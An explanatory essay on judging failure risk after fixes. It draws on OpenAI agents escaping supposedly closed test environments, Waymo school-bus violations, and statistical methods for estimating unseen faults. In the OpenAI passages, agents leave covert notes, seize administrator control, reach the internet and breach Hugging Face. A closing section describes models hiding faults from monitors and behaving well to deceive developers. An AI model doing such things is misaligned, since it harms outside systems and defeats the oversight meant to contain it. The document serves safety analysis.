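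The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit that had worked on Ariane 4, believing the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. They were wrong, and they lost the first Ariane 5 within a minute of its launch in 1996.

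## What happened when a fix was followed by the same kind of failure?

In two recent cases, a company fixed a failure and the same kind of failure then happened again. AI agents kept getting out of test environments that their developers believed to be closed, and driverless cars kept passing stopped school buses. Both cases have enough records with dates to examine what a reasonable person should have believed at each step.

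### The escapes at OpenAI

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computers. It switches off some safeguards to learn what the models could do without them, so it relies on the test environment to contain the models. According to OpenAI's incident report, published on 26 August 2026, the agents had no direct internet connection but could fetch software packages through a shared internal service.

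On 8 May an agent in a training run got a task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get out through the package service and failed. Within a week, other agents were using the service to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. Around then, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

One confirmed escape shows that an environment is not closed. From then on, OpenAI should not have relied on isolation in any test that used the package service until it had worked out how the agents got through. But the finding was not shared widely enough, and in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

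On 26 June, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. The alert may have seemed less serious than it was because hacking was expected in the test. But the responders had also found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach further into the network, which were not part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

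The agents' activity caused the service to fail on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered how much control the agents had and took the service offline. Over 5 and 6 July it rebuilt the service, blocked the weak points it had found and restricted what agents could ask for. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again. They had found a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

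Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks.

The July fix closed the routes that responders had found, which justified some confidence in the fix but not much confidence that no other route existed. Even if the three blocked attempts had been independent random trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate of such attempts would have been 63 per cent, and agents that learn from each refusal are harder to stop than random trials. Agents had also exploited two separate flaws in the service within about a month. The earlier calculation of how found faults change belief suggests that this should have raised the number of remaining flaws OpenAI expected.

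The fix also left the model unchanged. The research model behind most of the breach had trained while the notes and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. On 8 July, agents running on this model found a new way to leave notes in the rebuilt service.

### OpenAI's response and the September incident

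On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the service. A monitoring alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the breach. It announced this the next day.

This time OpenAI removed the package service from that research environment rather than only repairing it. It also initially denied all outgoing network access there and blocked the hacking test from running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Removing a service gives better grounds for confidence than repairing it, because removal works whatever other flaws the service has, though agents may still find a way through something else.

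The August plan is meant to address that possibility with several independent barriers around risky work, so that one broken barrier does not open a way out. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing. It expects staff to pause the work if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring because of this breach. Catching the breach in hindsight is like the shop's chatbot passing the courier test after training on couriers. It is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different kind of escape.

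OpenAI learned more from its search for related problems. It reviewed millions of records from past training and tests, and found that both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs that produced the research model. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. This points to a cause that OpenAI can address by removing or repairing tasks that may be impossible.

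According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, checked part of this in a 91-page analysis published on the same day as OpenAI's report, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period starts after the first fix, so it leaves out the warnings of May and June. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that a separate review by the same groups, published on 22 October, found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, and that OpenAI says it has fixed them but the reviewers had not verified this.

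The same kind of failure happened again on 20 September, on a smaller scale. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run had got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

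The September incident is evidence against the belief that OpenAI's training runs were closed by then. It is weaker evidence against the August plan, because OpenAI had described several of the plan's measures as still under way. A pause prevents further escapes while it lasts, but it does not show whether the next version of the environment will prevent them. Confidence should therefore rise only after the new barriers have withstood serious attempts to get through them.

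### One faulty scenario and a shared assumption

Other companies had escapes too. According to a commentary in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which models had reached real systems through test environments run by other firms. (Anthropic's later assessment covers four cases and describes how Claude wrongly believed it was in a simulation.) Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, so a developer who waited for complaints would have missed those cases.

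OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a test run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but it could reach the internet. The test's invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all came from the same problem in one test scenario. It fixed the problem and notified those affected.

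Runs of one scenario share a setup, like prompts written from one template, so failures are better counted by scenario than by run. Three cases in 141,000 runs is only about 1 in 47,000. But if the runs came from 200 scenarios and all three cases came from a single faulty one, then 1 scenario in 200 was open to the internet, and running the other 199 more often would not have made that one any safer. A single cause also means that several alarming announcements may have revealed only one fault, which one repair could remove.

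The breach of Hugging Face had a different cause. SC Media warns against conflating it with the Irregular case, and OpenAI also said the Irregular incident was separate, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The table shows what each repair leaves open.

| Incident | How agents reached real systems | What repairing that cause leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run by Irregular | One scenario had a working internet connection | Other scenarios and other testing firms |
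| OpenAI, 26 May | A flaw in the shared package service | Unknown flaws in the same service |
| OpenAI, 8 to 13 July | A further flaw in that service | Other services that agents can reach |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent got past a restriction on internet access | Other routes out of training runs |

In every row, people relied on the environment being closed when it was not. A developer who used neither Irregular's scenario nor OpenAI's package service could not have had these faults, but still had good reason to check her own environment, because two organisations had been wrong about theirs for unrelated reasons.

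She would need two kinds of check. The first is to try opening an outside website from inside the environment. This might have revealed the mistake in Irregular's environment, which was connected to the internet. OpenAI's environment had real barriers that capable agents could defeat, so it could have passed the same test shortly before an escape. The second check is to have somebody attack the barriers with at least as much skill as the agents inside. OpenAI says it is developing tools to do this regularly with its own models.

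SC Media also recommends keeping a dated record of the environment, network settings and safeguards for every test run. If a testing firm discovers months later that a setup was faulty, it can check these records and tell each customer which runs used that setup. Without the records, customers cannot tell whether their results came from the faulty setup, and they have to doubt all of them.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

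American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers coming from either direction on an undivided road must stop and wait. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly failed to do so.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports about a Waymo car, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus.

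In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. This change caused the feature to sometimes treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, so the car drove on before the bus had finished.

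Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the fix reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo knew of 12 police citations caused by the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. In December it issued a formal recall, although every car already had the new software.

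At this point there was good reason to believe Waymo had removed this fault, because its engineers had an explanation that fitted the timing and the fix addressed the cause directly. The failure should still have lowered confidence in the tests used to approve the August release, since a change apparently unrelated to school buses had made the cars drive past them.

There was much less reason to believe that the cars would now reliably stop for school buses. By 24 November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, according to an NHTSA official's email to Waymo (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the Austin incidents either led to no citation or had not been traced to the fault.

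Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. But that delay cannot explain Waymo's 20th citation of the school year, which it received on 1 December. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had told the district on 17 November that the problem was fixed.

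The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the company did test its software with Austin's school buses in December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

### A different cause in January

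The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives the preliminary findings on one incident.

On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was loading children. It then prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Waymo had recalled its software to fix a different fault. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote assistants at school buses.

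In both the recalled fault and the January mistake, though, the car slowed or stopped as it should, then went on too early because of a later judgement. The November fix dealt with one such judgement, made by the software. A wider fix would have covered everything that can make a waiting car move again, including advice from a person. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published these findings, so it may yet identify other causes.

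Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding, and that the NTSB added the incident to its investigation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished updating the cars. That is hard to reconcile with the district's early figures, in which 19 of the first 24 violations had occurred by 24 November. NHTSA may be counting many later incidents or leaving out some earlier ones.

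Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, and the vast majority of the thousands of violations that Austin recorded that school year involved human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure. Even if Waymo's cars pass stopped buses less often than human drivers do, that does not show that the November fix worked.

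The best evidence for the later fixes is Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026. That covers about five months of school, allowing for the summer holiday. If citations arrive independently, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on their rate at 0.6 a month, or about one every seven weeks. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo received five or six a month in Austin alone. So the rate has very probably fallen a great deal, provided that cameras and police are watching as closely as before. But five months without a citation would also be unsurprising if the cars still received one a year.

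### Which failures belong together?

A developer who wants to prevent the next failure has to guess which other situations share the last one's cause. Chang, Shen and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argue for this approach in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026). They describe a fatal crash in 2023 between a car and a parked fire truck. Because they know of no later reports of fire-truck crashes, they infer that the developer patched that situation. They say the same system had a potentially fatal crash at a parked school bus in 2025 because the patch had not covered service vehicles in general.

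The cited news stories concern Tesla, not Waymo. According to its headline, the 2025 story is about a test in which a Tesla knocked down child-sized dummies, not a real crash. Tesla's Autopilot was driving in 2023 and its FSD system in the test, so it is doubtful that both cases involved the same system. The example illustrates a narrow patch, but it is not good evidence that one happened.

Their mathematical argument does not depend on it. Majumdar and Chavan's formula showed that fixing whole families of failures takes far fewer rounds than fixing failures one at a time. Chang and colleagues add that broad fixes may be harder to get right. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 attacks in 100 families, a narrow fix works half the time. Removing all the attacks one at a time then takes about 15,000 rounds on average. If a broad fix works only one time in ten, removing them by family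 takes about 5,200. The broad approach is faster unless its fixes succeed less than about 3.5 per cent of the time.

Chang and colleagues accept that an urgent failure may need a narrow patch immediately, and that some failures don't belong to a useful family. They also assume that the developer has grouped the failures correctly, which is difficult to do in advance. They group theirs by what is on the road, such as service vehicles stopped near pedestrians. A developer who had grouped Waymo's failures that way would have tested fire trucks and ambulances next. But both recorded causes lay in the decision to start moving again, and the developer would have found the remote assistant's mistake sooner by testing that decision.

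## How can failures that no test has found be estimated?

A developer who traces a failure's cause knows where to look for related failures, but not how many failures of other kinds remain or how often users will encounter them. Statisticians have several ways to get some information about both from the pattern of failures her tests have already found. Each relies on an assumption that developers of AI systems can easily break.

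### Failures seen only once

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests of a coding assistant on tasks drawn at random from those its users set. She sorts the failures into kinds, such as deleting the wrong file or leaking a password, and 12 kinds turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next test will show a new kind of failure is

(number of kinds seen exactly once)/(number of tests) = 12/10,000 = 0.12 per cent.

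Any one of the 10,000 tests could have come last. It would then have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test had shown that kind, which is true of 12 tests. If the tests are independent draws from the same source, the next test should therefore have about a 12 in 10,000 chance of revealing a new kind of failure. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre.

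The result is the probability that a task will show a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. If users set the assistant a million tasks a day, about 1,200 of those tasks will show such a failure. The estimate doesn't show whether these failures belong to a dozen kinds or thousands, or how serious they are.

The estimate can also be far from the true chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from *N* tests is within 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*N*) of the true chance, whatever the mix of common and rare kinds. For 10,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 5.1 percentage points, which allows a true chance more than 40 times the estimate of 0.12 per cent.

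*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter bound. Developers usually check their results during testing and stop when they look good, which makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic. The paper's bound holds at every point in the testing simultaneously, so developers can stop at any time without invalidating the bound.

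The method treats testing as a series of bets against a claim, such as that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least 1 in 1,000. A gambler gains 0.1 per cent of her money on each test that shows no new kind of failure and loses 99.9 per cent on each test that shows one. If the claim is true, she at best breaks even on average, and the probability that she ever multiplies her money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. So if she does, the developer can reject the claim with 95 per cent confidence. With no new failures, this takes about 3,000 tests, the same number that the rule of three gives. A single new failure would take nearly all of this gambler's money, so Li and colleagues pool the winnings of many gamblers who stake different amounts and start at different times.

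On records of real coding sessions, their bound was lower than a standard Good-Turing bound, even one that allowed the developer only a single look. They also extended the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from that in real use, and to cases where an unreliable model labels most of the failures.

The estimate depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. A developer who treats every leaked password as the same kind will count fewer kinds that appear only once, and get a lower estimate, than one who separates leaks by email from leaks in a log file. Li and colleagues suggest a definition that suits the test-and-fix cycle, in which a failure is new if the fixes already made for earlier failures would not have prevented it. A developer who uses this definition can miscount if she misjudges her fixes, for example by believing that a fix for leaks by email also covers log files when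 it doesn't.

### Testing as a search for new species

Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how likely it is that the next insect they catch will belong to a species they haven't recorded. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, in which one program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make another fail. Each input counts as an insect, and the path it takes through the tested program's code can count as its species.

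Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably little bias and became more accurate as testing went on, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of independent draws. Böhme's explanation is that the rare behaviours already found provide information about the even rarer ones still missing. But the estimates cover only behaviour that the fuzzer can reach. If it never generates a file larger than one megabyte, for example, they don't account for crashes that only larger files cause.

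Counting paths lets a developer put an upper bound on the chance of a failure before any test has failed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that an input that revealed the first failure would also show a new species (here, a new path), so a failure can be no more likely than a new species. The bound is often loose. If 300 paths appeared once in 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 per cent, while the rule of three would give 0.03 per cent for independent tests. The 300 paths are better evidence of whether the tests are still reaching unfamiliar parts of the program, in which case it is too early to stop testing.

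### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture also comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist marks a netful, releases them and counts the marked fish in a second netful. Two teams of testers can estimate the number of faults in a similar way, provided they work separately.

Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 30. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults found and *m* in common, the estimate is

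*n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 20 × 15/10 = 30.

Together, the teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain unseen. This estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If the teams had found eight faults in common instead of ten, the estimated total would be 37.5, with about ten unseen.

The faults found by the first team serve the same purpose as planted faults in other studies. They are real, but they include only faults that one team was able to find. The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find these faults than any others, which is usually false. Suppose a system has ten easy faults, which each team finds with probability 0.9, and 50 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each team finds 14 faults, with 8.6 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 23 faults, with three or four missed by both teams. The actual total is 60, with about 41 missed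 by both.

Blind spots that the teams share are a worse problem. If neither team reads Welsh, 20 more faults that appear only in Welsh would change neither list, and the estimate would stay at 30. Two automated red teams built on the same language model, or trained on the same published collection of attacks, probably share many such blind spots. But if one team tests only conversations and the other only code, they will find few faults in common and the estimate will be far too high. A developer can reduce that error by giving both teams the same task, but the result is still closer to a minimum than a best guess.

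### A worst case for the faults that remain

The number of faults matters less to users than how often those faults cause failures. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive an upper bound on the failure rate without knowing how often any particular fault causes a failure.

Take a fault that causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour of use, and assume that developers remove it the first time it does. The probability that it survives *T* hours without causing a failure is e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718. It can only contribute to later failures if it survives, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* hours is

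λe^(−λ*T*).

The table shows this contribution after 10,000 hours for four possible faults.

| The fault causes a failure on average once in | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution, in failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 36.8 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1.0 |

A fault that fails often has almost certainly gone, and one that fails very rarely does little harm by staying. The worst fault lies in between. To find it exactly, differentiate the expression with respect to λ, which gives e^(−λ*T*)(1 − λ*T*). This is zero when λ = 1/*T*. Putting that value back shows that no fault can contribute more than 1/(e*T*), and therefore that *N* faults can contribute at most

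*N*/(e*T*).

If a system started with ten faults and has run for 10,000 hours, its expected failure rate is at most 10/(2.718 × 10,000) per hour, or about one failure every 2,718 hours. This rate is an average, so a failure may come much sooner.

The developer has to get *N* from somewhere else, such as her record with similar programs. If she uses a capture-recapture estimate that is half the true number, her "worst case" will be half what it should be.

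The bound also assumes that people use the system in the same way throughout, that every failure leads at once to a correct fix, and that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens when these assumptions fail. If each fault has to cause ten failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound is ten times higher. If users start doing something new with the system, the hours of use for faults in that area count from zero. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that occasional bad fixes hardly matter in the long run, because a new fault is subject to the same limit as an old one once enough time has passed. In the short run, however, a fault that a bad fix introduced 100 hours ago could by itself contribute one failure every 272 hours, ten times the limit for all ten original faults together.

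In Bishop and Bloomfield's data from an experiment on three programs with 31 faults in total, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. The only one far below the bound came from a fault that a correction had introduced. Telephone switches also mostly did better than the bound, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, but they seemed to get worse when installed at new sites, where customers used them differently. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most real systems.

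Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, later put a limit on the total number of failures instead of the rate. If each attempt to fix a fault succeeds with probability *p*, the fault causes 1/*p* failures on average before it is removed, so *N* faults cause an average of at most *N*/*p* failures over the life of the product. In his aviation example, one dangerous fault and fixes that work one time in ten lead to an average of ten dangerous failures, provided that nobody flies until each repair attempt is complete. Only one such failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, because pilots and backup systems usually cope, so the expected number of accidents is 0.01. This number roughly doubles if the planes keep flying during three months of repair work. The result is reassuring only because most failures are kept from causing accidents. If every failure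 caused one, the expected number of accidents would be ten even with the planes grounded during repairs.

### Forecasting the worst answer from a small test

The methods so far use only whether a test failed. With a language model, testers can also measure the chance of a harmful answer, since even a question that the model answered safely may have had a small chance of one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured that chance for each test question and used the highest values to predict the highest chance among many more questions.

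They found that the highest values tend to follow a pattern. If *p* is the chance of a harmful answer to the worst of *n* questions, then −log *p* falls by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In symbols, −log *p* = *Cn*^(−*k*), where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimated from the ten worst questions in the test. Here is an invented example in which the factor is one half:

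| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions would probably see no harmful answers. By extending the pattern, she could predict that 100,000 questions are likely to include one that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models from 2024 with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 questions, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the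 questions. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without such a forecast, a developer who has seen no failures would have little idea whether the worst case was one in a million or one in ten.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which the researchers could calculate from the model's word probabilities, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. The researchers also generated all the questions about one substance from the same instruction. Real questions are more varied, and the forecasts seem to do worse on them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real messages marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, it was too low by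 a factor of about 60.

They give two reasons why the forecast can be wrong. The pattern may not continue in the same way, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that occurs in real use. In one of their experiments, the most dangerous kind made up 0.32 per cent of inputs. A test of 44 inputs would contain none of that kind about 87 per cent of the time, while the 891 inputs that stood in for real use would contain about three. A forecast based on a test that missed them would describe only the ordinary inputs.

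Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In an artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks rarer. A version that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. They advise checking the result, as with any fix, with measures not used in the training.

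Measuring a small chance of failure for every question takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the number needed by a factor of 10 to 20, but requires access to the model's internal workings. The paper also shows that taking one answer per question can miss most of the questions that can produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

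The wording of a question also mattered. For one question, the worst of 25 innocent rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent. Angell and colleagues then used some of the reworded questions to predict the worst case among the others, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every question in the second group had close variants in the first, which made the task easier than predicting what real users will ask.

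### Probabilities too small to sample

A million random tests will almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs on one input in 10 billion, so they can't distinguish it from one that occurs on one input in 100 billion billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, named the task of telling such cases apart low-probability estimation. They defined it as finding the probability that a model's output has a certain property when its input comes from a specified source. They studied a very simple property, whether the model's next word is a particular one.

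Researchers have tried two approaches to estimating how often a model will produce a particular word when no test has made it do so. The first searches for inputs that produce the word, then corrects for the search having made such inputs much more common than they really are. The second uses the numbers inside the model just before it picks a word. It splits each input's set of numbers into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real inputs yield a million artificial cases. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

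In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared these approaches on words with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. ARC had established those probabilities by running each model on more than 4 billion inputs. The search often found nothing for the rarest words and returned an estimate of zero, the most dangerous mistake. Recombining the parts avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a 1 in 100 million chance could be broken into eight steps with a 1 in 10 chance each. This method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone looking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that errs on the high side.

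These models had between one and four layers, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and saying a particular word is very different from sabotaging a program. Parulekar and Liu mention other work from 2026 that estimates rare outputs without sampling, but only for networks with random, untrained parameters. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) is closer to practical use. It estimates how often 12 models, two of them frontier models, would consume extreme amounts of computing resources on a reference set of prompts. It also notes that OpenAI's method of continuing past conversations becomes uninformative when a behaviour is rare enough.

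### Where the estimates are weakest

None of these methods can account for a failure whose cause was absent when the developer gathered her data. Suppose Waymo had counted the kinds of failure in simulated drives that involved only its software. However many drives it ran, none could have included a wrong answer from a person in Michigan, so the Good-Turing estimate could have fallen almost to zero while the cause of the January incident remained. Two teams using the same simulator would both have missed that cause. Bishop similarly points out that if the specification of what a program should do omits some feature of the real world, tests based on it will omit that feature too.

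Attackers pose a different problem, because a failure rate describes inputs that arrive by some random process, and an attacker chooses which inputs to send. If a model fails on one random message in a billion, someone who finds such a message can send it repeatedly. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. The 25 innocent rewordings suggest that even a little searching can greatly change the odds of failure, and a real attacker would keep the most effective rewording and try variations of it.

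The estimates may also be wrong for a system that has changed since the tests, as nearly every newly fixed system has. Li and colleagues' bound relies on the assumption that the chance of a new kind of failure never rises as testing goes on. That is true while the model stays the same, but a retrained model may fail in ways its predecessor never did. The pattern behind the forecasts can change too, as Schwarzer and Niekum showed by deliberately altering it with a small amount of training. Developers have to gather the data again unless they can justify carrying over some of the old evidence, as conservative Bayesian inference allows.

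### What a developer can still report

She can give an estimate for the conditions she has sampled and list those she has not. The insurance company, for example, might report that it tested one version of its claims assistant on 10,000 typed English letters, drawn at random from last year's post, and that the chance of a new kind of failure on the next such letter is about 0.12 per cent. Its list of untested conditions would include handwritten letters, letters in Welsh, customers who are trying to cheat, and any version trained after the test.

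Some of these entries can be quantified. Suppose handwritten and Welsh letters make up 4 per cent of the post. The company knows nothing about how the assistant handles them, so in the worst case every one produces a new kind of failure. The chance for the post as a whole could then be as high as 4 per cent plus 96 per cent of 0.12 per cent, or about 4.1 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a stricter calculation that also counts conditions appearing in the data fewer times than a chosen minimum. Three handwritten letters among the 10,000 would then not be enough to take handwriting off the list.

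The company can't estimate such a number for cheating customers, because their share of the post may rise as soon as one of them succeeds. For the other letters, it can use the figures to decide where to test next. Testing another 10,000 typed letters could lower the 4.1 per cent by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, while testing a few hundred handwritten and Welsh letters could remove most of it.

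## Can trial and error be enough, or is other evidence needed?

Developers have to base any estimate of unseen failures on failures that someone has already observed. If an AI system's worst failures give no sign until it is too late to correct them, its developer can test, fix and estimate with great care and still be unprepared. In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that the greatest dangers are of this kind.

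### Failures that stay hidden or come too late

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth thinks that if this works for advanced AI, people will probably survive its arrival. He reasons that if AI does kill everyone, trial and error has probably failed, and he wants safety researchers to concentrate on cases where it fails.

Trial and error could fail if AI abilities jumped so suddenly that the first system after the jump had to be right, or if a model behaved well in tests to deceive its developers. Wentworth spends more time on simpler failures that require neither. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some bugs, but they also stop the program from reporting errors, so customers have as much trouble as before and the executive hears less about it.

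He thinks preference training works in much the same way. People reward answers that look good to them, which removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they overlook. This can happen without the model being clever or intending anything. OpenAI's experiment with penalties for suspicious reasoning fairly closely matches the dashboard, because the model cheated less but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained.

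Testers may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI model designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage, and it works as promised. If nobody asks whether the design could become a bomb, testers won't find out, however much they test it as a generator. Asking a second AI for the right questions helps only people who can judge its answers. Wentworth compares people who can't to a medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder. One adviser warns him that the powder will explode and another describes a harmless ceremony, and he knows too little to tell which is wrong.

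Other problems take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test would have shown the damage it did over decades. If an AI system caused a harm that took 20 years to show, and developers replaced their models every six months, they would release 40 generations before they learned of the harm.

### What early failures can teach

Wentworth concedes that preference training fixes some problems. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many it hides and how much damage those do. Suppose a model has 100 visible faults. A visible fault causes one failure in use before developers fix it, while a hidden one causes 20 before anyone notices. Without this training, users would meet 100 failures. If training removes 90 faults and hides ten, they would meet 200. If it removes 98 and hides two, they would meet 40. Training therefore does more harm than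 good if it hides more than five of the 100 faults.

Developers could estimate that share by planting faults, training against them and then looking for them with a method they had not used in training. But if a single hidden fault could cause an irreversible disaster, even one in 100 may be too many.

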